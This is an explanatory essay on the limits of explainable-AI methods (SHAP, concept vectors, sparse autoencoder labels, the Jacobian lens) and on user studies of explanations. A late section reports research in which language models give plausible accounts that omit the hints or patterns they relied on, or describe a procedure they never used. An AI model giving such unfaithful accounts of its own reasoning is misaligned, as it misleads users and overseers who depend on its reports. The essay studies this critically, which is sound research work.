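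A dishonest lender could exploit SHAP's use of unrealistic combinations of feature values. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminated illegally when given realistic applicants but behaved differently on the unrealistic combinations, so SHAP's explanations made the models look fair.

The "conditional" choice uses only values that could plausibly go with the known ones. This avoids impossible applicants, but it can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use if that feature helps predict one it does. That could help a regulator who suspects that postcode stands in for race, but it would confuse a developer who wants to know what the model's formula contains.

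Duplicate features also change the scores. In the earlier example, income and postcode added 20 points to Ines's risk and had Shapley values of 13 and 7. Suppose those values were calculated from conditional average predictions, and the bank now adds a feature for town. Each postcode covers exactly one town, so the new feature adds no information and the predictions stay the same.

Three features can be added in six orders. Income adds 10 points in the two orders where it comes first and 16 in the four where it follows postcode or town, so its score is now the average, 14. Postcode and town get 3 each. Postcode's score has therefore fallen from 7 to 3, although the model's prediction for Ines hasn't changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that if one duplicated feature is sensitive and the other isn't, two fairness audits of the same model could report different numbers.

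One proposed remedy is to give the credit to whichever feature causes the other. But the bank may not know which one does, and the scores would depend on how much it knows about the causes.

### The guarantor nobody looked at

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees that prediction. A set is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee.

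One of their examples uses a rule with three yes/no features, which could describe how a lender decides on loans. Existing customers get a loan if they have a good repayment record, and new customers get one if they have a guarantor. An existing customer with a bad record and a guarantor applies, and the lender refuses her. Her status and record are enough to determine the refusal, so having a guarantor makes no difference.

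Yet the guarantor gets a Shapley value of +1/8. To see why, assume that each feature is equally likely to be yes or no, as Huang and Marques-Silva do, and take the average over the six orders:

- In three orders, the guarantor comes before the customer's status. Each time, learning of the guarantor raises her chance of approval by 25 percentage points, because she might still be a new customer.
- In the other three, her status is already known and the guarantor changes nothing.

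The average is 12.5 points, or 1/8.

The opposite error occurs for an existing customer with a good record and a guarantor. Her status and record guarantee that the lender approves her. But her status gets a Shapley value of zero, because it raises her chance by 25 points in one order, lowers it by 25 in another and makes no difference in the rest. Huang and Marques-Silva also found rules with four features in which both errors occur for the same case, so that an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one.

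A defender of Shapley values could reply that they measure how much each fact changes the expected result for someone who starts out knowing nothing about the applicant, and learning about a guarantor would make that person expect a better result. The score also depends on whom the applicant is compared with. If the lender compared the refused applicant with an approved existing customer, the guarantor would get a score of zero, because neither person's result depends on having one.

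That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it doesn't help the refused applicant. She would take the guarantor's score to mean that the lender had counted the guarantor in her favour, when the lender had ignored the guarantor. Huang and Marques-Silva suggest ranking features by how often they appear in the minimal sets, with more weight for smaller sets. This would give the guarantor a score of zero, but a complex model may have far too many sets to list.

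### Correct answers that disagree

Different methods often rank the same features differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) called this "the disagreement problem" and found that practitioners usually settled it with rules of thumb.

Some disagreement comes from approximation. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the rankings from the SHAP software with exact Shapley values for 3,200 cases from six small datasets. The software got the whole ranking right in only 113 cases, or 3.5%. A swap between two nearly equal features counts as much as any other error, so this figure probably overstates the problem.

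Methods can also disagree when every calculation is exact. These are the scores for the failing pump without drift, where the first sensor reads 3 and the drift sensor reads 0:

| Method | First sensor | Drift sensor | What the scores describe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | +1 | −1 | The change in output if a reading rises by one |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | +3 | 0 | The difference from a pump with two readings of zero |
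| Interventional SHAP | 0 | +1 | The difference from the average output, with missing readings taken from any pump |
| Conditional SHAP | +0.5 | +0.5 | The same difference, with missing readings taken only from pumps that match the known one |
| Pattern | +1 | 0 | How each reading varies with the output across all four pumps |

Integrated gradients gives the drift sensor a score of zero here only because its reading equals the baseline. For the failing pump with a drift of 2, it would give the sensor −2.

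All five methods describe the model correctly, so looking for a faulty one won't settle this. An engineer who wants to know which sensor detects faults should use the last row. She should use the first row to find out how the output would change if the drift sensor's reading shifted by one unit.

Wang and colleagues propose comparing models instead of methods. A researcher trains several models that predict about equally well and checks whether their explanations are similar. In their simulations, agreement between explanations was a good sign that the scores matched the true effects, especially their ranking. But agreement wouldn't reveal that a feature is a suppressor. Every accurate linear model of the pumps has to subtract the drift, so the drift sensor would be scored as important in all of them.

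### The same score for opposite behaviour

Ines most wants to know which way to move a feature, and her Shapley values may not tell her. Kumar and colleagues show this with a model that has one feature:

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

The feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes the average output 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so her feature gets a score of +2. Any change to x would lower her output, but she might take the positive score to mean that a higher x would help.

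A second model, f(x) = 2x, also has an average output of 0, and someone with x = 1 again gets an output of 2 and a score of +2. This time, a higher x would raise the output. The two models' explanations are identical, and no other way of dividing the credit could distinguish them, because the only feature's score has to account for the whole difference from the average.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that importance scores may be no better than guessing at showing how a model's output responds to changes in a feature. The result covers methods that meet the completeness and linearity conditions, including SHAP and integrated gradients. It applies when the model could be any of a wide range of functions, as a neural network could.

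The theorem means that a score alone can't guarantee the answer when nobody knows the shape of the model. It doesn't mean that scores usually mislead. If the bank's model is known to be linear, for example, Ines can work out the direction from her score and the average balance, since a positive score for an above-average balance means that a higher balance raises her risk. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then running the model on suitably changed inputs. The bank could try several balances for Ines and see how her risk changes, without calculating any importance scores.

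### What a score can answer

Haufe and colleagues describe three people with different questions about a model, and say that no current method can serve all three. A developer wants to know which features the model uses so that she can remove the rest. A physician wants to know whether it relies on a feature with no biological relevance, and a regulator wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects its decisions.

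Most attribution methods are designed to answer the developer's question. Even for her, the answer depends on the method's reference and how it treats correlated features, so she needs to know both. A score can also give the physician or the regulator a reason to investigate. To complete the investigation, they need to know how the data arose, for example whether a hiring test underrates women, and the model's formula doesn't contain that information.

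Researchers can at least check whether a method measures what they think it does. Wilming, Budding and colleagues built artificial images in which they knew which pixels were related to the outcome and which only carried noise. Most of the methods they tried, including LIME and SHAP, couldn't distinguish the two. Failure on such a simple problem is a good reason to doubt a method, though success wouldn't prove that it works on real scans.

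Questions about changing the world are harder to answer. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof by Karimi and others that recommending such changes generally requires complete knowledge of the causes at work, which observational data alone can't provide. A hotel chain that wanted to know whether breakfast satisfies its guests could instead run an experiment, improving breakfast at randomly chosen hotels and comparing the guests' ratings with those at its other hotels.

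## Can the features a model uses be put into human concepts?

The hotel chain can run its experiment because everyone knows what "breakfast" means. Many learned features have no name, so the person reading an explanation has to supply one, and that name may be wrong.

*Semantic match* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2023) compares a blood-pressure reading with a pixel. A doctor learns something from a systolic pressure of 180 even if she knows nothing else about the patient. If an explanation ranks blood pressure first, she knows which feature the score belongs to, though she may still misread the score. She learns nothing from the brightness of one pixel, because only a pattern across many pixels, such as the outline of a kidney, means anything to her. A heatmap colours a region without naming the pattern, so she has to decide what she sees there. Cinà and colleagues say there is a semantic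 match when the explanation has a clear meaning and the person reads the same meaning into it.

Tables can also contain patterns without names. Two blood measurements may together indicate a stage of kidney damage that has no column of its own. Cinà and colleagues place text and time series between tables and images, because some words mean little out of context. Even a clear column name can mislead. In the pneumonia records that Caruana and colleagues studied, a "heart rate" of zero apparently meant that the patient's heart rate was normal.

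### The husky and the flute

Cynthia Rudin gives a well-known example of a heatmap that is easy to misread. A network classified a photograph of a husky, and the heatmap of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked almost identical to the one for "transverse flute". The husky heatmap highlighted the snout and a paw, so most people who saw only that heatmap would conclude that the network had recognised a dog's face.

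Both heatmaps may be accurate. The same pixels can affect the scores for two classes in ways that a heatmap doesn't show, because it shows only where the pixels are. Even if the pixels in a face affected a score, that doesn't establish that the network detected a face. Heatmaps are much better at revealing that a model relies on something irrelevant, such as the snow behind the wolves, than at confirming that it relies on the right features.

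Cinà and colleagues propose checking such a reading in both directions. Suppose a heatmap of a dog seems to highlight its tail.

1. Collect other cases with similar heatmaps. Do they all highlight tails?
2. Collect other pictures of animals with tails. Do they all produce similar heatmaps?

A picture of a panther is also relevant, because the network might use tails to recognise several animals. If similar heatmaps also appear for pictures of rope, the network may be responding to anything long and thin. If white tails never produce them, the concept "tail" is too broad.

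*Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) measures how well a model's explanations match a researcher's hypothesis of the form "if A, then B". For example, if a street scene contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, then at least 80% of the attribution falls inside a box around the crossing. The simplest score is the share of cases meeting A that also meet B. Because a cut-off like 80% is crude, the paper also measures how far the explanations typically are from one that fits the hypothesis, and whether that distance separates the cases that fit from those that don't.

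In one experiment, researchers trained a network on pictures of four to nine coloured shapes to classify the red shape as big or small compared with the others. It was right 91.5% of the time. The correct answer depends only on the red shape, the largest and the smallest, but SHAP tended to place less than half of the attribution on those three. The researchers concluded that the network relied on accidental clues.

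That conclusion may be premature, because a network can't find the largest shape without comparing it with the others. SHAP also scores a shape by what happens when others are missing, and the second-largest shape matters whenever the largest is missing. SHAP would therefore give the other shapes some attribution even for a perfect classifier, though perhaps not this much.

A harder problem is that the experiment measured where the attribution fell, not what the network detected there. For example, the heatmaps for "husky" and "flute" would both pass a test for "attribution on the dog's face".

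### Patterns that people can't see

Sometimes there may be no human concept to find. The best-known evidence comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For a task with two classes, labeled −1 and +1, they call a feature f useful if it tends to agree with the label y:

E[y × f(x)] > 0

They call it robustly useful if it still agrees after an opponent has made the worst possible small change, δ, to the image:

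E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

They wanted to know whether a network could learn a task from features that pass only the first test. Their procedure was:

1. Train an ordinary network on small photographs in ten classes, a standard dataset called CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training photograph, such as a dog, and choose a wrong class for it, such as "frog".
3. Adjust the pixels very slightly until the network classifies the photograph as a frog. To a person, it still looks like the same dog.
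4. Label the altered photograph "frog", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
5. Train a new network on the altered photographs and test it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

A person looking at the new training set would think almost every label was wrong. The researchers repeated the experiment with larger photographs from ImageNet, grouped into nine classes.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet groups |
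| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, every class relabeled as the next one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The 43.7% in the last row is the most informative result, because a network that learned from the visible content would learn to call dogs frogs and would get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong. This network must have learned from the tiny changes, which resemble patterns that also occur in real photographs of frogs.

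Others have narrowed the claim. In a published discussion of the paper, Gabriel Goh showed that some recognisable features had leaked into the random version, though not into the version that relabels each class as the next. Preetum Nakkiran built altered images that fooled a network but were useless for training a new one, so not every such alteration contains a predictive pattern. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that the patterns lose most of their value for networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of images. The patterns may therefore depend heavily on one style of training.

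It is also a little too strong to say that people can't see these patterns. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two slightly altered copies of a picture and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even though neither looked like one. This is a weak influence on a forced choice, and nobody could explain their choice by pointing to the pattern. The original result is still good evidence that some predictive patterns have no ready counterpart in human concepts, but it doesn't show how much a typical model depends on them.

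### Testing a network for stripes

When a concept does have a name, a researcher can test whether a trained network responds to it. A concept bottleneck model has to include its concepts from the start. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors for networks that somebody has already trained. To test whether "striped" matters for "zebra":

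1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations (the outputs of the units) in one hidden layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction that points from "random" towards "striped".
4. For each zebra photograph, calculate how the network's zebra score would change if its activations moved slightly along v.
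5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the zebra score would rise.

The quantity in step 4 is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) is the activations and h is the rest of the calculation of the zebra score. If S(x) is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the concept's score is 0.9. Almost any direction gives some score, so the researchers repeat the procedure with many random sets and keep the concept only if its scores differ reliably from those of meaningless directions.

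The score measures how often a concept helps, so a concept that helps in 90 of 100 photographs scores 0.9 whether its effect is tiny or huge. The vector v can also stand for the wrong thing. If all the striped pictures happen to show animals outdoors, v may partly point towards grass.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined this method and several related ones. It found that explanations of the same model changed greatly with the dataset that supplied the concepts. Many of the concepts were also harder for a network to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain, so it is doubtful that the network had used them to identify those classes. Some methods use hundreds of concepts, but the paper's studies with people found that the practical limit was 32 or fewer.

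Another limit of choosing concepts in advance is that the researcher can test for "striped" but will never find a pattern she didn't think of.

### Labels for learned features

Sparse autoencoders start from the network instead. A language model stores its state at each layer as a long list of numbers, x, and a single number in it often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a much longer one, f, and then tries to recover the original:

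f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes x̂ as close as possible to x while keeping most of f at zero. Each entry of f is a learned feature, which "fires" when it is above zero. According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), typically under 1% of the features fire on any one input. Its examples include a feature that might fire on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another that might fire on misspellings such as "freind".

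Nothing in the training gives these features names. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, a person or another model has to label them afterwards by looking at what makes them fire, and a label that works on one set of texts may fail on another. An autoencoder often has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, so language models usually write the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a public system for this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a typical recipe:

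1. Collect passages where the feature fires, up to ten of the strongest and five from each quarter of its range.
2. Ask a language model to describe in one sentence what they have in common.
3. Give a different language model only this sentence and some new passages, and ask whether the feature fires on each.
4. Compare its answers with what the feature did.

The choice of silent passages matters in step 3. The label "sport" is enough to tell a football report from a recipe, even if the feature fires only on football. The procedure therefore includes harder passages, on which a similar feature fires but this one doesn't.

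Feature labels can be vague and inconsistent. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces ordinary language with a structured notation, which was as accurate and more concise, and helped people form accurate ideas of what features do. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), a program proposes competing labels and tests them with new prompts. The resulting labels were better than those written in one attempt.

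People can use the best labels to predict accurately when a feature will fire. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read a feature's label and a passage and judged whether the feature would fire. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. But the features came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary features.

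Kim and colleagues looked at a complete set of 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting features with a program that learned from their judgements and classified the rest.

| | Judged by hand | Well explained (by hand) | Well explained (all) | No coherent pattern (by hand) | No coherent pattern (all) |
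| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First expert | 88 | 47% | 51% | 18% | 43% |
| Second expert | 85 | 47% | 46% | 24% | 45% |
| Third expert | 106 | 58% | 45% | 24% | 46% |

About half of the features appear to have good labels. The evidence that most of the others have no pattern to describe is weak, because the experts found far fewer incoherent features by hand than the program did. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the program had picked difficult cases for the experts, but the program's own classifications were also poor. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experts' judgements scored between 0.60 and 0.65 for agreement with a reference set, and the program's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. One of the researchers had made the reference set with help from a language model, so it isn't an independent standard.

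By contrast, purely automatic checks were too lenient. Fixed score thresholds, used in place of the experts, classified 58% of the incoherent features in the reference set as well explained.

A good label can also hide a strange way of dividing words between features. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked fine alone, and an expert noticed the problem only when reading the two side by side.

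### What a feature does

A label written from passages describes when a feature fires, but an end user usually wants to know how the feature affects the answer, and the two can be quite different.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses a statistical method to rank features by how closely their activity was associated with the model's output on the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

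They chose that example after seeing the results, but the pattern held across four combinations of model and autoencoder. When they switched off single features, predictions based on firing got the direction of the effect right in only 17–35% of cases. Predictions from the model's gradients were right in 91–97%. (The first figure is below one half probably in part because the method predicts no effect at all for some features.)

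Guo and colleagues didn't test written labels, but a label based on the passages that activate a feature relies on the same kind of evidence as their weaker method. Paulo and colleagues partly address this with a score for how well people can interpret the effects of changing a feature. It explained some features that the usual scores had missed.

### The words a language model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the effect on the output. They studied Anthropic's Claude models with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it calculates how a small change in the model's internal state would change the final state, at the same point in the text and at later ones, and averages the result over a thousand prompts:

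J = E[∂(final state) / ∂(state at this layer)]

Multiplying the current state by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of tokens (words or parts of words) that the state would tend to make the model produce.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6, so the answer depended on a learned feature that has a human name. In 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

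The lens can put only a small part of the model's internal state into words. The researchers split the model's representation of a concept into a part made of up to 16 word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance. Yet when they swapped only that part, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

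Variance measures the size of a signal, not how many ideas it contains, so it can't show that over 90% of what a model uses is beyond human concepts. The lens is also limited to single tokens, so a concept like "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Much of what lies outside the wordable part seems to be grammar and bookkeeping, for which people often have terms.

In one experiment, the model read passages broken into lines of similar length. When it continued a passage, it broke its own lines at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. They then swapped every number in the forties for one in the sixties, which changed the answer to 65 but didn't move the line breaks. The model had used the line length without representing it in words, although "46 characters" is a concept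 anyone can understand.

The lens has clear weaknesses. Its results are noisy in the early layers, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of some of the top-ranked words even in later layers. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), Yan, Ding and colleagues analyse the lens mathematically as an average forecast of what the model will soon output. If this analysis is right, the lens is better at finding ideas the model is about to express than ones it uses only in the background.

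Natural language autoencoders avoid the single-word limit because they are trained to describe an internal state in English sentences. Gurnee and colleagues warn that such methods take more compute and may produce descriptions with no basis in the state.

### Teaching people the machine's concepts

All these methods translate a model's features into ideas people already have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried the reverse with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human.

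"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal state that separated its chosen lines of play from worse ones. It kept a direction only if it was teachable, meaning that a weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves after training on positions that illustrated it. The direction also had to be new, judged by comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones. These directions had no names, so the researchers used chess positions to teach them.

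Four grandmasters solved a set of puzzles without help, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles that illustrated the same ideas. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

This is encouraging evidence that people can learn a feature that has no name. But the study had only four players and few puzzles, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The players may have picked up AlphaZero's general style rather than the particular ideas. A player could also choose AlphaZero's move without knowing why it is good.

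Grandmasters have spent most of their lives learning to see patterns on a chessboard. A radiologist might take a course on a model's features if it helped her find tumours, but Ines can't be expected to study her bank's model to find out why the bank refused her.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words for machine concepts. Existing words fit human concepts, and applying them to a machine's concepts encourages people to see what they expect. A useful new word would be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative.

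As a demonstration, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word let a user control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. In both cases, the model learned something people already understand. Explaining a model's features is harder because people have to learn the model's concepts, and nobody can adjust a person's understanding by training a few numbers.

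Giving a feature a new name does little by itself to help users understand it. Zytek and colleagues' car example has a feature labelled only "x12", which is already a new word. The word would become useful only if drivers had seen enough examples to predict when x12 would be high and how that would affect a car's speed.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can make any of these results easier to read. Given Ines's contributions, it could write, "The main reason was your card balance of $6,250, which is higher than most borrowers'." In *Tell Me a Story!* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023), a language model turned SHAP scores into short narratives, and over 90% of the members of the public surveyed found them convincing.

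That result concerns plausibility. It is fairly easy to check separately whether a narrative is faithful to the scores, because a program can extract the features it mentions and compare their order, direction and values with the originals. *How Good Is My Story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) proposes measures of this kind.

Such a check can miss causes that the language model adds. Suppose Ines reads that living in the north raised her risk "because unemployment is higher there". The region, the direction and the 0.2 may all be correct, but nothing in the score supports the reason. A safer design would let the language model reword the scores but not add causes, unless the bank supplied them from its own records. The narrative would still repeat any fault in the scores, such as importance assigned to a suppressor variable.

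Language models can also explain their own answers in words, without giving the reader a list of scores to compare. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their explanations sounded sensible but almost never mentioned the pattern.

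Newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer did better, but still not well. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, compared with about 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Both models are now well over a year old, so these figures may not describe current models.

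Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's account of its calculation with the calculation itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation is easy to understand and the method is correct, but the model hadn't used it.

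The lens experiments suggest that such accounts aren't always baseless. In one, the model silently chose a sport, and "soccer" appeared in the lens before it answered. When the researchers swapped in "rugby", the model reported rugby. A model may therefore report an intermediate idea like "spider" quite accurately and still give a false account of a procedure it never represents in words. If so, a user should trust the first kind of statement more than the second, but she can't tell from the text which kind she is reading.

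### Experiments that would settle it

Researchers have mostly tested labels on features that already looked promising, or with language models as judges. A better experiment would start with the features that most affect a model's output, whether or not anyone can describe them. Take the neural network that Ines's bank might have used:

1. Find the learned features that change its predictions most, and have someone label them.
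2. Give loan officers the labels alone. Ask them to predict when each feature fires, including on deliberately similar cases, and what happens to the risk score when someone switches it off.
3. Keep only the features whose labels pass both tests, and retrain the network's last step on them.
4. Compare its accuracy with the original network's on new applicants.

If the smaller network predicted default almost as well, human concepts would be enough for this task. The retraining in step 3 avoids the strange inputs that make removal tests hard to interpret.

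A large drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the remaining features might be untranslatable or the labels might just be bad. To tell which, the researchers could teach people the remaining features through examples, as they did with the grandmasters, and compare them with a group that practised on the same cases without being told when the feature fired. If the first group learned to predict the feature, people could understand it and just didn't have a word for it.

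Even after long practice, people might fail to learn some features that a second network could learn easily from the same examples. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found are the obvious ones to test first.

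## Do explanations help users decide, and should testing replace them?

Loan officers could learn to predict every labeled feature in the bank's network and still approve and refuse the same applicants as before, including those the network had misjudged. Researchers test whether explanations improve decisions by showing the explanations to some people and not others, then comparing the two groups' decisions.

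The experiments measure several things that don't always change together. Satisfaction is how much people like or trust an explanation. To measure understanding, researchers often ask people to predict the model's output. Decision accuracy is how often people reach the right answer with the model's help. Overreliance is following the model's advice when it is wrong, and it can grow while accuracy stays the same.

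Suppose a model gives the right advice in 80 of 100 yes/no cases. In the other 20, a user who rejects the advice gets the right answer.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without explanations | 68 | 8 | 68 + 12 = 80 |
| With explanations | 72 | 12 | 72 + 8 = 80 |

The explanations lead people to follow four more pieces of good advice and four more of bad advice. Accuracy stays at 80%, but people now follow 60% of the bad advice instead of 40%.

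### An apartment with three bathrooms

Rudin recommends short formulas that people can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested such formulas in four online experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw the same eight facts about each apartment. One group had no model to help them. The others all saw the same predicted prices, but for some the model used only two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used all eight. Half of each of these two groups saw the model's weights, and the other half saw only its predictions. Participants who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

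The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed it no more closely than people followed the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following either model exactly would have given better estimates, on average, than adjusting its predictions. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights did worse because they stayed closer to the model's inflated price. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, gave similar results. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices.

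Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. This experiment also measured how far the model changed people's minds:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is a person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is her final estimate. Someone who moves from $900,000 to $1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.1 million scores 0.5, because she has moved halfway to the prediction. People's scores did not differ significantly between the two-feature model with visible weights and the eight-feature model with hidden weights.

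In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a red notice that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't see the notice, visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model. The notice essentially eliminated this difference. Participants didn't have to guess the model's prediction in this experiment, so the earlier results can't be due only to people sticking to a high guess they had just entered.

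These experiments are good evidence that people can understand a model better and still be worse at noticing its mistakes. They are weaker evidence about which features an explanation should use, because all eight features were familiar. The researchers acknowledge that people may have found it odd for a model to count bathrooms and ignore bedrooms. The eight-feature model also gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, because that number is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and some people may have thought this was an error.

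The weights did help the researchers themselves. The researchers could see from them that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, so they knew what sort of apartment it would misprice.

### Clear explanations and false confidence

An explanation can also be easy to understand and still lead people to a false conclusion. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of two simple models, a logistic regression and a decision tree. Each person judged one statement about something the explanation showed and another about something it left open. A counterfactual, for example, doesn't show how important the features it changes are to the model.

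People understood feature-importance lists and pictures of the model's decision boundary better than counterfactuals or descriptions of the model's structure. But they drew more unsupported conclusions from the lists and pictures. Those who misread an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. All the explanations were faithful to the model, so the mistakes came from how people read them.

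Users' satisfaction is even weaker evidence that an explanation is good. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) cite research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones.

### People and models working together

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people and a model do better together than either does alone. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. The researchers chose models about as accurate as the people, so that each could catch some of the other's mistakes.

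The models' advice improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right, much as in the invented table above.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the people or the AI working alone by about 0.23. The losses were in decision tasks. Combinations tended to outperform both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI at the task. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference.

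That last result is weaker evidence than a large experiment would provide, because it compares different studies. Researchers may have been more likely to add explanations to difficult tasks, for example, which would hide a benefit. The comparison with AI alone matters only where an organisation could let the AI decide alone. A hospital that requires a doctor to make each diagnosis would care more about the gain of 0.64.

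### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the largest experiments with professionals. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

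Clinicians judged two cases without help and six with a model's predictions. Half of them also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Some of the models were deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

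The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, reports the results for all the groups. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows the change in accuracy from that baseline, in percentage points.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions caused a loss of 9.1 points in the group that saw explanations and about two points more in the group that did not. The heatmaps may have reduced the loss, but the difference was not statistically significant. Afroogh and colleagues quote only the 9.1-point loss, which a reader could easily take as evidence that the explanations caused it.

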